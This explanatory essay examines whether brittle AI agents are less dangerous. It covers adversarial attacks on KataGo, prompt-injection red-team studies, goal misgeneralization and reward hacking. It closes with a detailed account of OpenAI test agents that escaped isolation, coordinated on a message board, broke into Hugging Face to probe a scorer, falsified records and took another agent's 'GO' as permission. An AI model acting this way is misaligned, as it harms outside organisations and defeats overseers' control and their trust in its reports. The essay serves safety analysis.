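This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement directly to pretrained models, with no imitation stage, and still found that the range of solvable problems shrank. The two studies differ in other ways that may matter more. Yue and colleagues saw the starting models catch up after tens or hundreds of attempts, but Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, so they could have missed a later crossover. Their small model also had much more left to learn about school mathematics than the larger Qwen models did. Zhang and colleagues' explanation covers both results, although nobody has yet tested it on models as large as those people use.

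Bansal and colleagues also showed that reinforcement can begin surprisingly early. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it raised the model's score on the school problems from about 2% to about 18%. The researchers left out the early runs that didn't improve at all, so a typical run would look worse than these figures. Four billion tokens is still about as much as four people would read in their lifetimes at two hours a day, and a fifth of the training text was high-quality mathematics.

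Their results on harder, competition-style problems are the best evidence of where the ability came from. Direct reinforcement worked less well on these problems. Making the model four times as large improved its scores before reinforcement but did not make reinforcement more effective. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining data made reinforcement much more effective, so the pretraining data largely determined how much the model could gain from reinforcement.

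### Rewards from the start

Han and colleagues, who tested models on the programming languages Brainfuck and Befunge in 2025, drew the opposite lesson from the failures of pretrained models. They thought reinforcement at the end of training comes too late to free a model's reasoning from the phrasing it learned during pretraining, so they proposed using rewards to teach reasoning from the beginning.

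They knew that a network with random weights would rarely earn a reward for reasoning in ordinary language. They therefore suggested training first on simple artificial tasks, to give the model a prior for reasoning that could later transfer to language and take the place of the one from pretraining. They also wanted the model to see only a small amount of text at a time, so that it would have fewer accidental patterns to exploit. It would look up facts in a separate memory.

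Go offers some support for this idea. DeepMind's later programs learned without any human games and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had studied them. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program that plays itself always has an equal opponent, so even a beginner wins half its games and can learn from the results. Writing an essay or giving legal advice produces no comparable result to learn from.

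The Carnegie Mellon results count against replacing pretraining altogether, since reinforcement failed on a subject the models had hardly read about. They count less against starting with easy artificial tasks, because gradually harder tasks might give the model enough early successes. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reinforcement could teach both the basic skills and the ability to combine them without any imitation first. No one has shown that it can do so for anything as broad as language.

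A more modest version of the idea has better support. Bansal and colleagues got good results by applying reinforcement and imitation at the same time, and they describe other projects that use rewards during pretraining. In some of them, the model writes reasoning before it predicts the next piece of text. The knowledge in these projects still comes from the text, and the reward affects how the model uses it.

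### What this means for the critics' claim about deep RL

The experiments support the critics' view of agents that start with random weights. Reinforcement learning builds on what a network can already do, so these agents have to find their first successes by luck. On this evidence, more reinforcement alone would not have given the Atari agents the breadth of a language model. Kurenkov's diagnosis was the most accurate, and Dubey and colleagues had shown that people depend on prior knowledge too.

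The broader claim that deep RL itself is at fault is wrong, because reinforcement has also helped models handle new problems. It taught a Llama model to combine functions when imitation of the same problems did not. In experiments by Chu and colleagues, it helped models cope with changed rules, while imitation made them worse at this. CALM shows that a pretrained model could also be as narrow as any game agent until researchers found better ways to train it. Pretraining provided most of the breadth, and reinforcement made it dependable and extended it somewhat.

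That division is less certain for the strongest models. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and laboratories have not published comparable tests of systems like Astra. If a laboratory uses as much computing for reinforcement as for pretraining, reinforcement could contribute much more than it did in the academic experiments.

The critics were also less accurate about timing than about causes. In February 2018, Irpan reasonably expected a good real-world prior to be very hard to design, but OpenAI released the first GPT model four months later.

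## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The Atari agents failed when somebody changed a game they had mastered. Researchers can also look for failures deliberately, by training a second agent only to beat the first. Programs like AlphaZero ought to hold up well against such an opponent, because they learn by playing copies of themselves. If a program has a flaw that an opponent could exploit, its copy should find it, and further training should remove it. By this reasoning, a program far stronger than any person should have no weakness that a poor player could exploit.

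### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on simulated humanlike robots in *Adversarial Policies*. The games included a penalty shootout, a form of sumo wrestling, and one in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finishing line. Another group had trained the robots by self-play for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues stopped one robot from learning further and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

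In the running game, the new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in its input with a constant value. Without this information, the runner beat the strange blocker 99% of the time, but it lost 78% of games against the ordinary blocker, up from 47%. Information about the opponent's body normally helps the runner, but the strange blocker had learned postures that made that information harmful.

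The runner's losses can't be put down to unfamiliarity alone, even though it had never practised against an opponent lying on the ground. A blocker that moved at random or simply went limp won less than 1% of games, so the runner could cope with strange opponents that had not been trained to beat it. In the penalty shootout, random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity may explain more there.

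Retraining the runner against the strange blocker cut that blocker's wins from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The retraining had still helped somewhat, because the new blocker had to trip the runner.

But these robots were clumsy and well below human level, so a defender of deep RL could reasonably say that a more skilful agent would not fall for such tricks.

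### How KataGo loses

To test that reply, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learns by self-play and chooses its moves using a neural network and search, much as AlphaZero does.

The attacking program, or adversary, started with random weights. It played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first matched it with weak versions saved early in KataGo's training. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search further ahead.

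The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed when its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, even though it was losing under the computer scoring rules it had trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, after using only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training had. One of the researchers accepted, in a comment on Marcus's blog, that the trick would not work in ordinary human play.

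Wang and colleagues therefore stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary, which won by capturing stones. They estimated that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it spends 4,096 steps, called visits, exploring continuations before each move. At that setting, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

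The adversary is a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it. Over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It plays weak moves from the start, and in a typical game KataGo's estimate of its own chances of winning passes 90% within ten moves. The adversary recovers only by capturing one very large group of stones, which people seldom allow. It was also at some disadvantage because it planned its moves as if people would reply the way KataGo does, but the researchers doubted that a better model of human play would have helped much.

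A person can copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same public server, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. He also won when he gave it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Pelrine was not a professional. Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, describes him as ranked second among American amateurs.

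The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

### Rings of stones

In Go, neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a few stones that look lost and lets KataGo surround them with stones that gradually join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, slowly enough that KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo could save itself by capturing the stones inside the ring, a move that a player with only a few months' experience might find. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often just one move before.

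David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network learned a way of counting a group's empty neighbouring points that works when the group branches like a tree but fails when it forms a loop. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems about whether a group will survive. Wu replied in a comment that KataGo's success on those problems supported his explanation, since the failures appeared specifically where there was a large ring.

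Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by taking positions containing a ring and changing the colour of one stone, or two neighbouring ones, to break it. They chose stones whose colour made practically no difference to the score, the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

More search helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. The researchers took five positions in which KataGo, with a million visits per move, had made the mistake that lost the game. When they gave it a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five. The adversary had also adapted to deeper search. On average, the capture came about six moves after the decisive mistake when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and about eight moves after when it used 10 million.

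### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove a weakness that people can describe in a paragraph.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing rings of stones. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later versions of KataGo that had practised on rings for a year or more.

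For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they changed the type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large groups. The researchers trained a new program around a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly.

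They then trained a new adversary against each defended program. The last column of the table compares the computing used to train each adversary with that used to train the program it attacked.

| Program | KataGo-style search, visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Practice on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
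| Practice on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Practice on rings, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and one newly trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The hardened version was weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the undefended 2022 version. The result for the transformer is less serious than it looks, since that program had trained only briefly and its adversary had used several times as much computing. But even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it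 at 512 visits.

Most of the new attacks still used rings. They differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer confirmed that even the odder-looking variants were attacks on rings. One attack, which the researchers called the gift attack, was really new. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

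Tseng and colleagues tested the programs for what they called human robustness. A program lacks it if, at some point in a game it lost, a person of ordinary skill could have taken over without knowing what came next and reliably done much better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because they made mistakes that an amateur can avoid practically every time. Another group's network from the same year, which combined convolutional and transformer designs, resisted ring positions better than a conventional network but was still vulnerable.

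The transformer result makes it unlikely that the network's design is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays an equal opponent with the same habits may hardly ever see a ring of stones in danger. The CoinRun agents similarly coped with whatever had varied in training. Tseng and colleagues also note that training against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so a more efficient way to generate varied attacks might produce a robust program.

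### Whether KataGo understands Go

In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus took Pelrine's victory as support for his long-standing argument. He had always wondered whether AlphaGo really understood Go or relied on massive data. He concluded that nobody can be sure such systems will apply what they know in new circumstances, and that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the layers in a network, not to conceptual depth.

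The single-stone experiment is the best evidence for his view. Someone who knows why a surrounded group dies applies that knowledge to a ring, and an irrelevant stone does not change their mind. The failed defences also support him, because KataGo practised on many rings and still mishandled slightly different ones.

But KataGo judges nearly all other groups correctly, including ones in positions it has never seen. If Wu is right, it has a general method with a specific error, rather than a store of memorized positions. The comparison with people is also somewhat biased in their favour. A person who lost a group this way would learn from it by the next game, while KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout the match. And nobody has searched for a professional's blind spots with six years of a graphics processor's time, as training the adversary required. Marcus is right that KataGo lacks something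 a beginner has, but the result doesn't show that it lacks concepts altogether.

Stuart Russell, who had said in 2016 that AlphaGo's techniques might be more powerful than people had thought, co-authored both the robot study and the KataGo study. Marcus quotes him as telling the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". Russell was criticising people who saw a program beat champions and assumed that it could do everything a champion can. That criticism, which Brooks also made about chess programs, holds whether or not KataGo understands Go.

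A third reading is that the same system can be very strong and also fail badly, so neither is evidence against the other. KataGo's record against champions did not reveal the ring problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. Someone who had seen only the lost games would have taken KataGo for a beginner, though it beats nearly everyone who plays it normally. The word "superhuman" is accurate for its average play but not for its worst, and the title of the forum post on which Wu commented relies on the worst-case sense. This reading fits the evidence best because it explains both the wins and the losses without treating either as misleading.

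### Hostile inputs to language models

Language models trained with reinforcement learning also remain vulnerable to text written to make them misbehave. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's models resisted most but not all such text, and that a newer release did worse than the one before it.

The risk is greater when a model works as an agent and reads web pages or messages written by strangers. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences for such agents against attackers who adapt to each defence, and found the same imbalance as in Go. Developers can train a filter to catch known kinds of hostile text, but attackers can then look for something it misses. The most robust defences restricted which sources an agent could draw on when it took an action, rather than trying to recognize hostile text. The study ran each test only once, so it is better evidence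 that adaptive attacks can succeed than of how often they do.

The parallel with KataGo is limited. KataGo loses because it misjudges the board, whereas hostile text usually makes a language model do something its developers tried to prevent, even though the model may understand the text perfectly well. Still, pretraining gave language models the prior knowledge that Kurenkov thought game agents needed, and they remain vulnerable to opponents who look for their weak points.

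## Whether a brittle agent is less dangerous

The fourth step of the sceptical argument is that only a general and robust agent would be dangerous. KataGo is a reason to doubt this, because it beats nearly everyone at Go yet loses to a trick that a beginner could anticipate. A similar system in charge of something more important would usually perform very well but occasionally fail badly.

Whether brittleness is reassuring depends on what "dangerous" means. An agent may cause an accident because it fails in conditions unlike those it trained in. It may keep its skill but use it for the wrong goal. Or it may resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. People who called fear of AI premature, such as Etzioni, were mostly answering predictions of a machine takeover, which would involve resistance. Each kind of danger requires a different degree of robustness.

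### Accidents in unfamiliar conditions

A lack of robustness causes this kind of accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) counted it among the main hazards of machine learning before most of the sceptical essays appeared. The paper defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and chose five problems for the field to work on. One was distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions different from those in its training.

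"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an imaginary cleaning robot as its running example. Harsh chemicals that the robot had found useful on a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office. If the office had pets, which the robot had never seen before, it might try to wash them with soap.

Amodei and colleagues worried most about systems that fail without any sign of doubt. Some of them had found that speech recognizers trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. An agent that controls a power grid might overload it because it is confident, but wrong, that one region has a shortage. They therefore wanted a system that usually performs well in new conditions and also detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. The Amidar agent of 2018 did neither, since its network kept predicting more reward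 than the agent earned.

The harm from such a failure depends largely on what the system is connected to. An Atari agent that fails only loses points. Amodei and colleagues noted that a system that only makes recommendations has limited potential for harm, whereas one that runs an industrial process can do damage that people can't necessarily correct. Engineers can sometimes add a fixed safeguard, such as a rule that makes a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, but this works only if they know beforehand what might go wrong.

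Other early AI safety researchers also counted fragility as a hazard. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a 2018 scheme by Ortega and Maini that divided safety problems into specification (giving the system the right goal), robustness, and assurance (understanding and controlling it). A robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it has never encountered one has a robustness problem.

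The fourth step of the argument is therefore backwards for accidents. A sceptic can fairly reply that the dispute was not about accidents. A faulty machine damages whatever it controls until somebody withdraws it, and engineers have long dealt with such hazards. Amodei and colleagues also wanted to discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligence, because they thought it made the debate needlessly speculative. But this reply weakens the argument's conclusion to the claim that brittle agents won't take over, and such agents could still be unsafe to use.

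### The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal is a better test of the premise, and the best-known example is a game agent. Cobbe and colleagues had used the game CoinRun to show that agents trained on enough levels can cope with new ones. But the coin was always at the far right of the level, so an agent that had learned to get the coin would have behaved identically to one that had learned to run right.

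Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. They contrasted it with a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck.

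An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes pick it up, because the coin often lies on its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a study named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.1% of new levels. The baseline for collecting it in passing was 55.5%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

The agent might have been aiming for the wall at the end of each level rather than just running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it.

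They also gave a formal definition of the difference between the two failures. Let τ be the path an agent takes, meaning the sequence of its positions and moves. One explanation of the path is that the agent was pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule d with no aim, as a simple device would. Each explanation covers many possible rewards or rules, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

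p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules d

Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new situation but p_agent is on average greater than p_device. The researchers calculated both probabilities for simple paths on a small grid. For an agent that reliably went to where the goal had been in training, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was 99.99%. For one that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, it was about 7%. The calculation is impractical for anything much larger, so for CoinRun they had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

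Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. In one, an agent needed a key to open each chest and earned a reward for each chest it opened. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good habit. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. They compared this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

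The CoinRun agent needed some robustness to fail in this way, since an agent that fell into the first pit on an unfamiliar level would never have reached the end. Langosco and colleagues list training varied enough to produce robust skills as a condition for goal misgeneralization, so the sceptics' premise is partly right. But the failure did not require generality, because the agent could play only CoinRun. The agent also combined robust skills with a brittle goal. The premise leaves out this combination because it treats robustness as a single quality that an agent either has or lacks.

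The researchers thought that a capable agent with the wrong goal might be more dangerous than one that fails, because it can use its skills to bring about very bad situations. They wrote that the only risk from a failure of capability is of "accidents due to incompetence". Their own agents harmed nobody, so this is an argument about more powerful systems rather than a finding.

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents coped with coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area. In both games the researchers knew what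 to vary, but the designers of a real system have to guess which features of its training might be misleading.

### The boat that went round in circles

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal in familiar conditions. In a boat-racing game OpenAI used in 2016, the designers wanted the agent to finish the race, but it earned its reward by hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more points than finishing. Irpan was annoyed when OpenAI first published the example, because he thought it "blindingly obvious" that agents do strange things when the reward is wrong. He later admitted that the video of the boat was the most compelling illustration he could find.

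Colleagues had told him similar stories. One agent, which had to move around a room, learned to leave it as fast as possible, because leaving ended the episode and staying mostly brought penalties. A simulated robot arm had to reach a point above a table, and learned to hit the table so hard that the table fell over and moved the point to the end of the arm.

The boat earned a great deal of reward, but that reward did not match what its designers wanted. The CoinRun agent had the right reward but earned little of it once the coin had moved. A designer can correct the boat by changing the reward, but has to change the training levels to correct the CoinRun agent.

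The boat also needed less robustness because its game hadn't changed. An agent that couldn't have handled any other course could still go round in circles on this one. The shortcut-taking Atari agents fall somewhere in between. Blüml and colleagues describe them as "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons" and call their policies misaligned. But the Pong agent that watched its opponent's paddle lost when the paddle stopped moving, and it didn't go on to do something else skilfully, so its failure was one of capability.

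Amodei and colleagues treated cases like the boat as reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its eyes. They expected the problem to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and pointed out that an agent that has found an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop.

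### Resisting people

The sceptics' premise is most convincing for deliberate resistance, which needs the most robustness. An agent that tries to stop people from switching it off has to cope with one unfamiliar situation after another, because its opponents will set up a new one when their first attempt fails. KataGo can't do this even in Go, where a human amateur who has learned the right trick can beat it.

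Limited forms of resistance need much less. Amodei and colleagues considered a crude way to make an agent careful, penalizing it for any difference between the current state of the world and its initial state. Such an agent would avoid breaking things, but it would also try to prevent changes made by others, including people. It would get in people's way without any idea of what they wanted.

Langosco and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may seek power and deceive its operators, since being switched off would prevent it from reaching the goal. That prediction is about highly advanced systems, and no CoinRun agent did anything like it. If the prediction is correct, an agent could resist people simply because it has a goal and understands that they might stop it from reaching that goal.

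### The best case for the premise

The sceptics have two good arguments that brittleness makes an agent safer even when its goal is wrong. The first is that people can easily notice and stop an agent that fails often. The boat's designers could see the problem by watching a race. Amodei and colleagues accepted that the flaws of the relatively simple systems of 2016 might never appear, or that developers could correct them without much harm. Their example was an advertising system with an obvious fault. Its owners would find the fault in testing or replace the system after a temporary loss of revenue.

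The other is that errors multiply over a long plan. If an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the plan, the chance of completing n steps is

pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step plan about 90% of the time, a 100-step plan 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan about once in 23,000 attempts. Taking over anything important would presumably require many steps, against opposition, so an agent with even a small error rate would almost certainly fail along the way.

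The formula assumes that one mistake is fatal, which is often false. Suppose the agent notices 90% of its mistakes and can retry a step as often as needed. A step then fails permanently only about once in 1,000 times, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 36%. Much of the practical difference between the Atari agents and current language models comes from this ability to recover, since a model that runs its own code can detect a failure and try again. The longer tasks that models now complete in METR's tests are evidence of the same improvement.

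Many agents working together change the result even more. If one agent in a hundred can manage a particular step, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 agents trying independently will succeed, and if it tells the others, they can all continue from there. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance is lower. An agent can also do harm without completing its plan, for example at step 40 of a plan that fails at step 60.

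### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They reported their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

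OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. It had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

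Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. They had soon found a way to cheat, but they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. They examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the reasoning, and the investigators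 did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

The assumption about the scorer was wrong. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so agents that already had it could have passed by submitting it, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early reports had made the agents sound more innocent. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

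This is skilful pursuit of the wrong goal, and it resembles both examples from games. OpenAI compares it to the boat, and found that similar cheating had become more common in a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. But the July attack also resembles the CoinRun case, because it earned the agents nothing, as running to the right did once the coin had moved.

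### Unreliable agents, successful attack

The agents were brittle. Besides misunderstanding the scorer, several appear to have crashed their own runs with risky experiments, and some got in the way of others' work. A single agent making mistakes like these would probably not have got far, as the error-multiplication argument predicts. But when one agent's run ended, its discoveries stayed on the message board for the others. Wijk and colleagues thought the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone.

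The agents' restraint was also brittle, which made them more dangerous. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that its next step would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as permission and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 active during the main period of the attack joined in. Good behaviour also depended on a model's surroundings much more than hacking skill did. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product.

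The evidence of deliberate resistance is weaker. Agents frequently reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, and about 7% of the records the investigators studied contained entries that agents had falsified. In every case the investigators saw, the agents said they tampered with the records to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

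The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they said they could not rule out having missed stronger cases. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Whether anyone noticed

The incident also tests the claim that failing agents are easy to notice and stop. The agents were easy to notice, as they seldom tried to hide from people and on 4 July overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services so badly that it went down. OpenAI repaired the service, accidentally wiping an earlier message board, and restarted the tests. But the agents had built a new board by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

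Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

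A security alert finally led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, and once it understood what was happening, it began stopping the tests the same day. The sceptics were right that the agents were noticeable, but the harm was already done, because noticeable behaviour can be stopped only if somebody is watching and understands what they see.

The protection that brittleness provides may also weaken as agents improve. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". Better agents would presumably waste less effort and cause fewer outages, so the same behaviour would attract less attention.

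### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The kind of danger this shows depends on whether the models knew the targets were real. If they thought the organisations were part of the exercise, they were doing what the testers had asked in conditions the testers had not intended. The break-ins would then be accidents, but they happened because the models were good at the task. If the models knew the targets were real and carried on, the case is closer to the one at OpenAI, though on neither reading were they resisting people.

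The sceptics were right that harm on this scale takes ability, since an agent that plays Breakout could not have attacked a computer system. But being able to do that was enough, and neither company's models had to be reliable at anything else.
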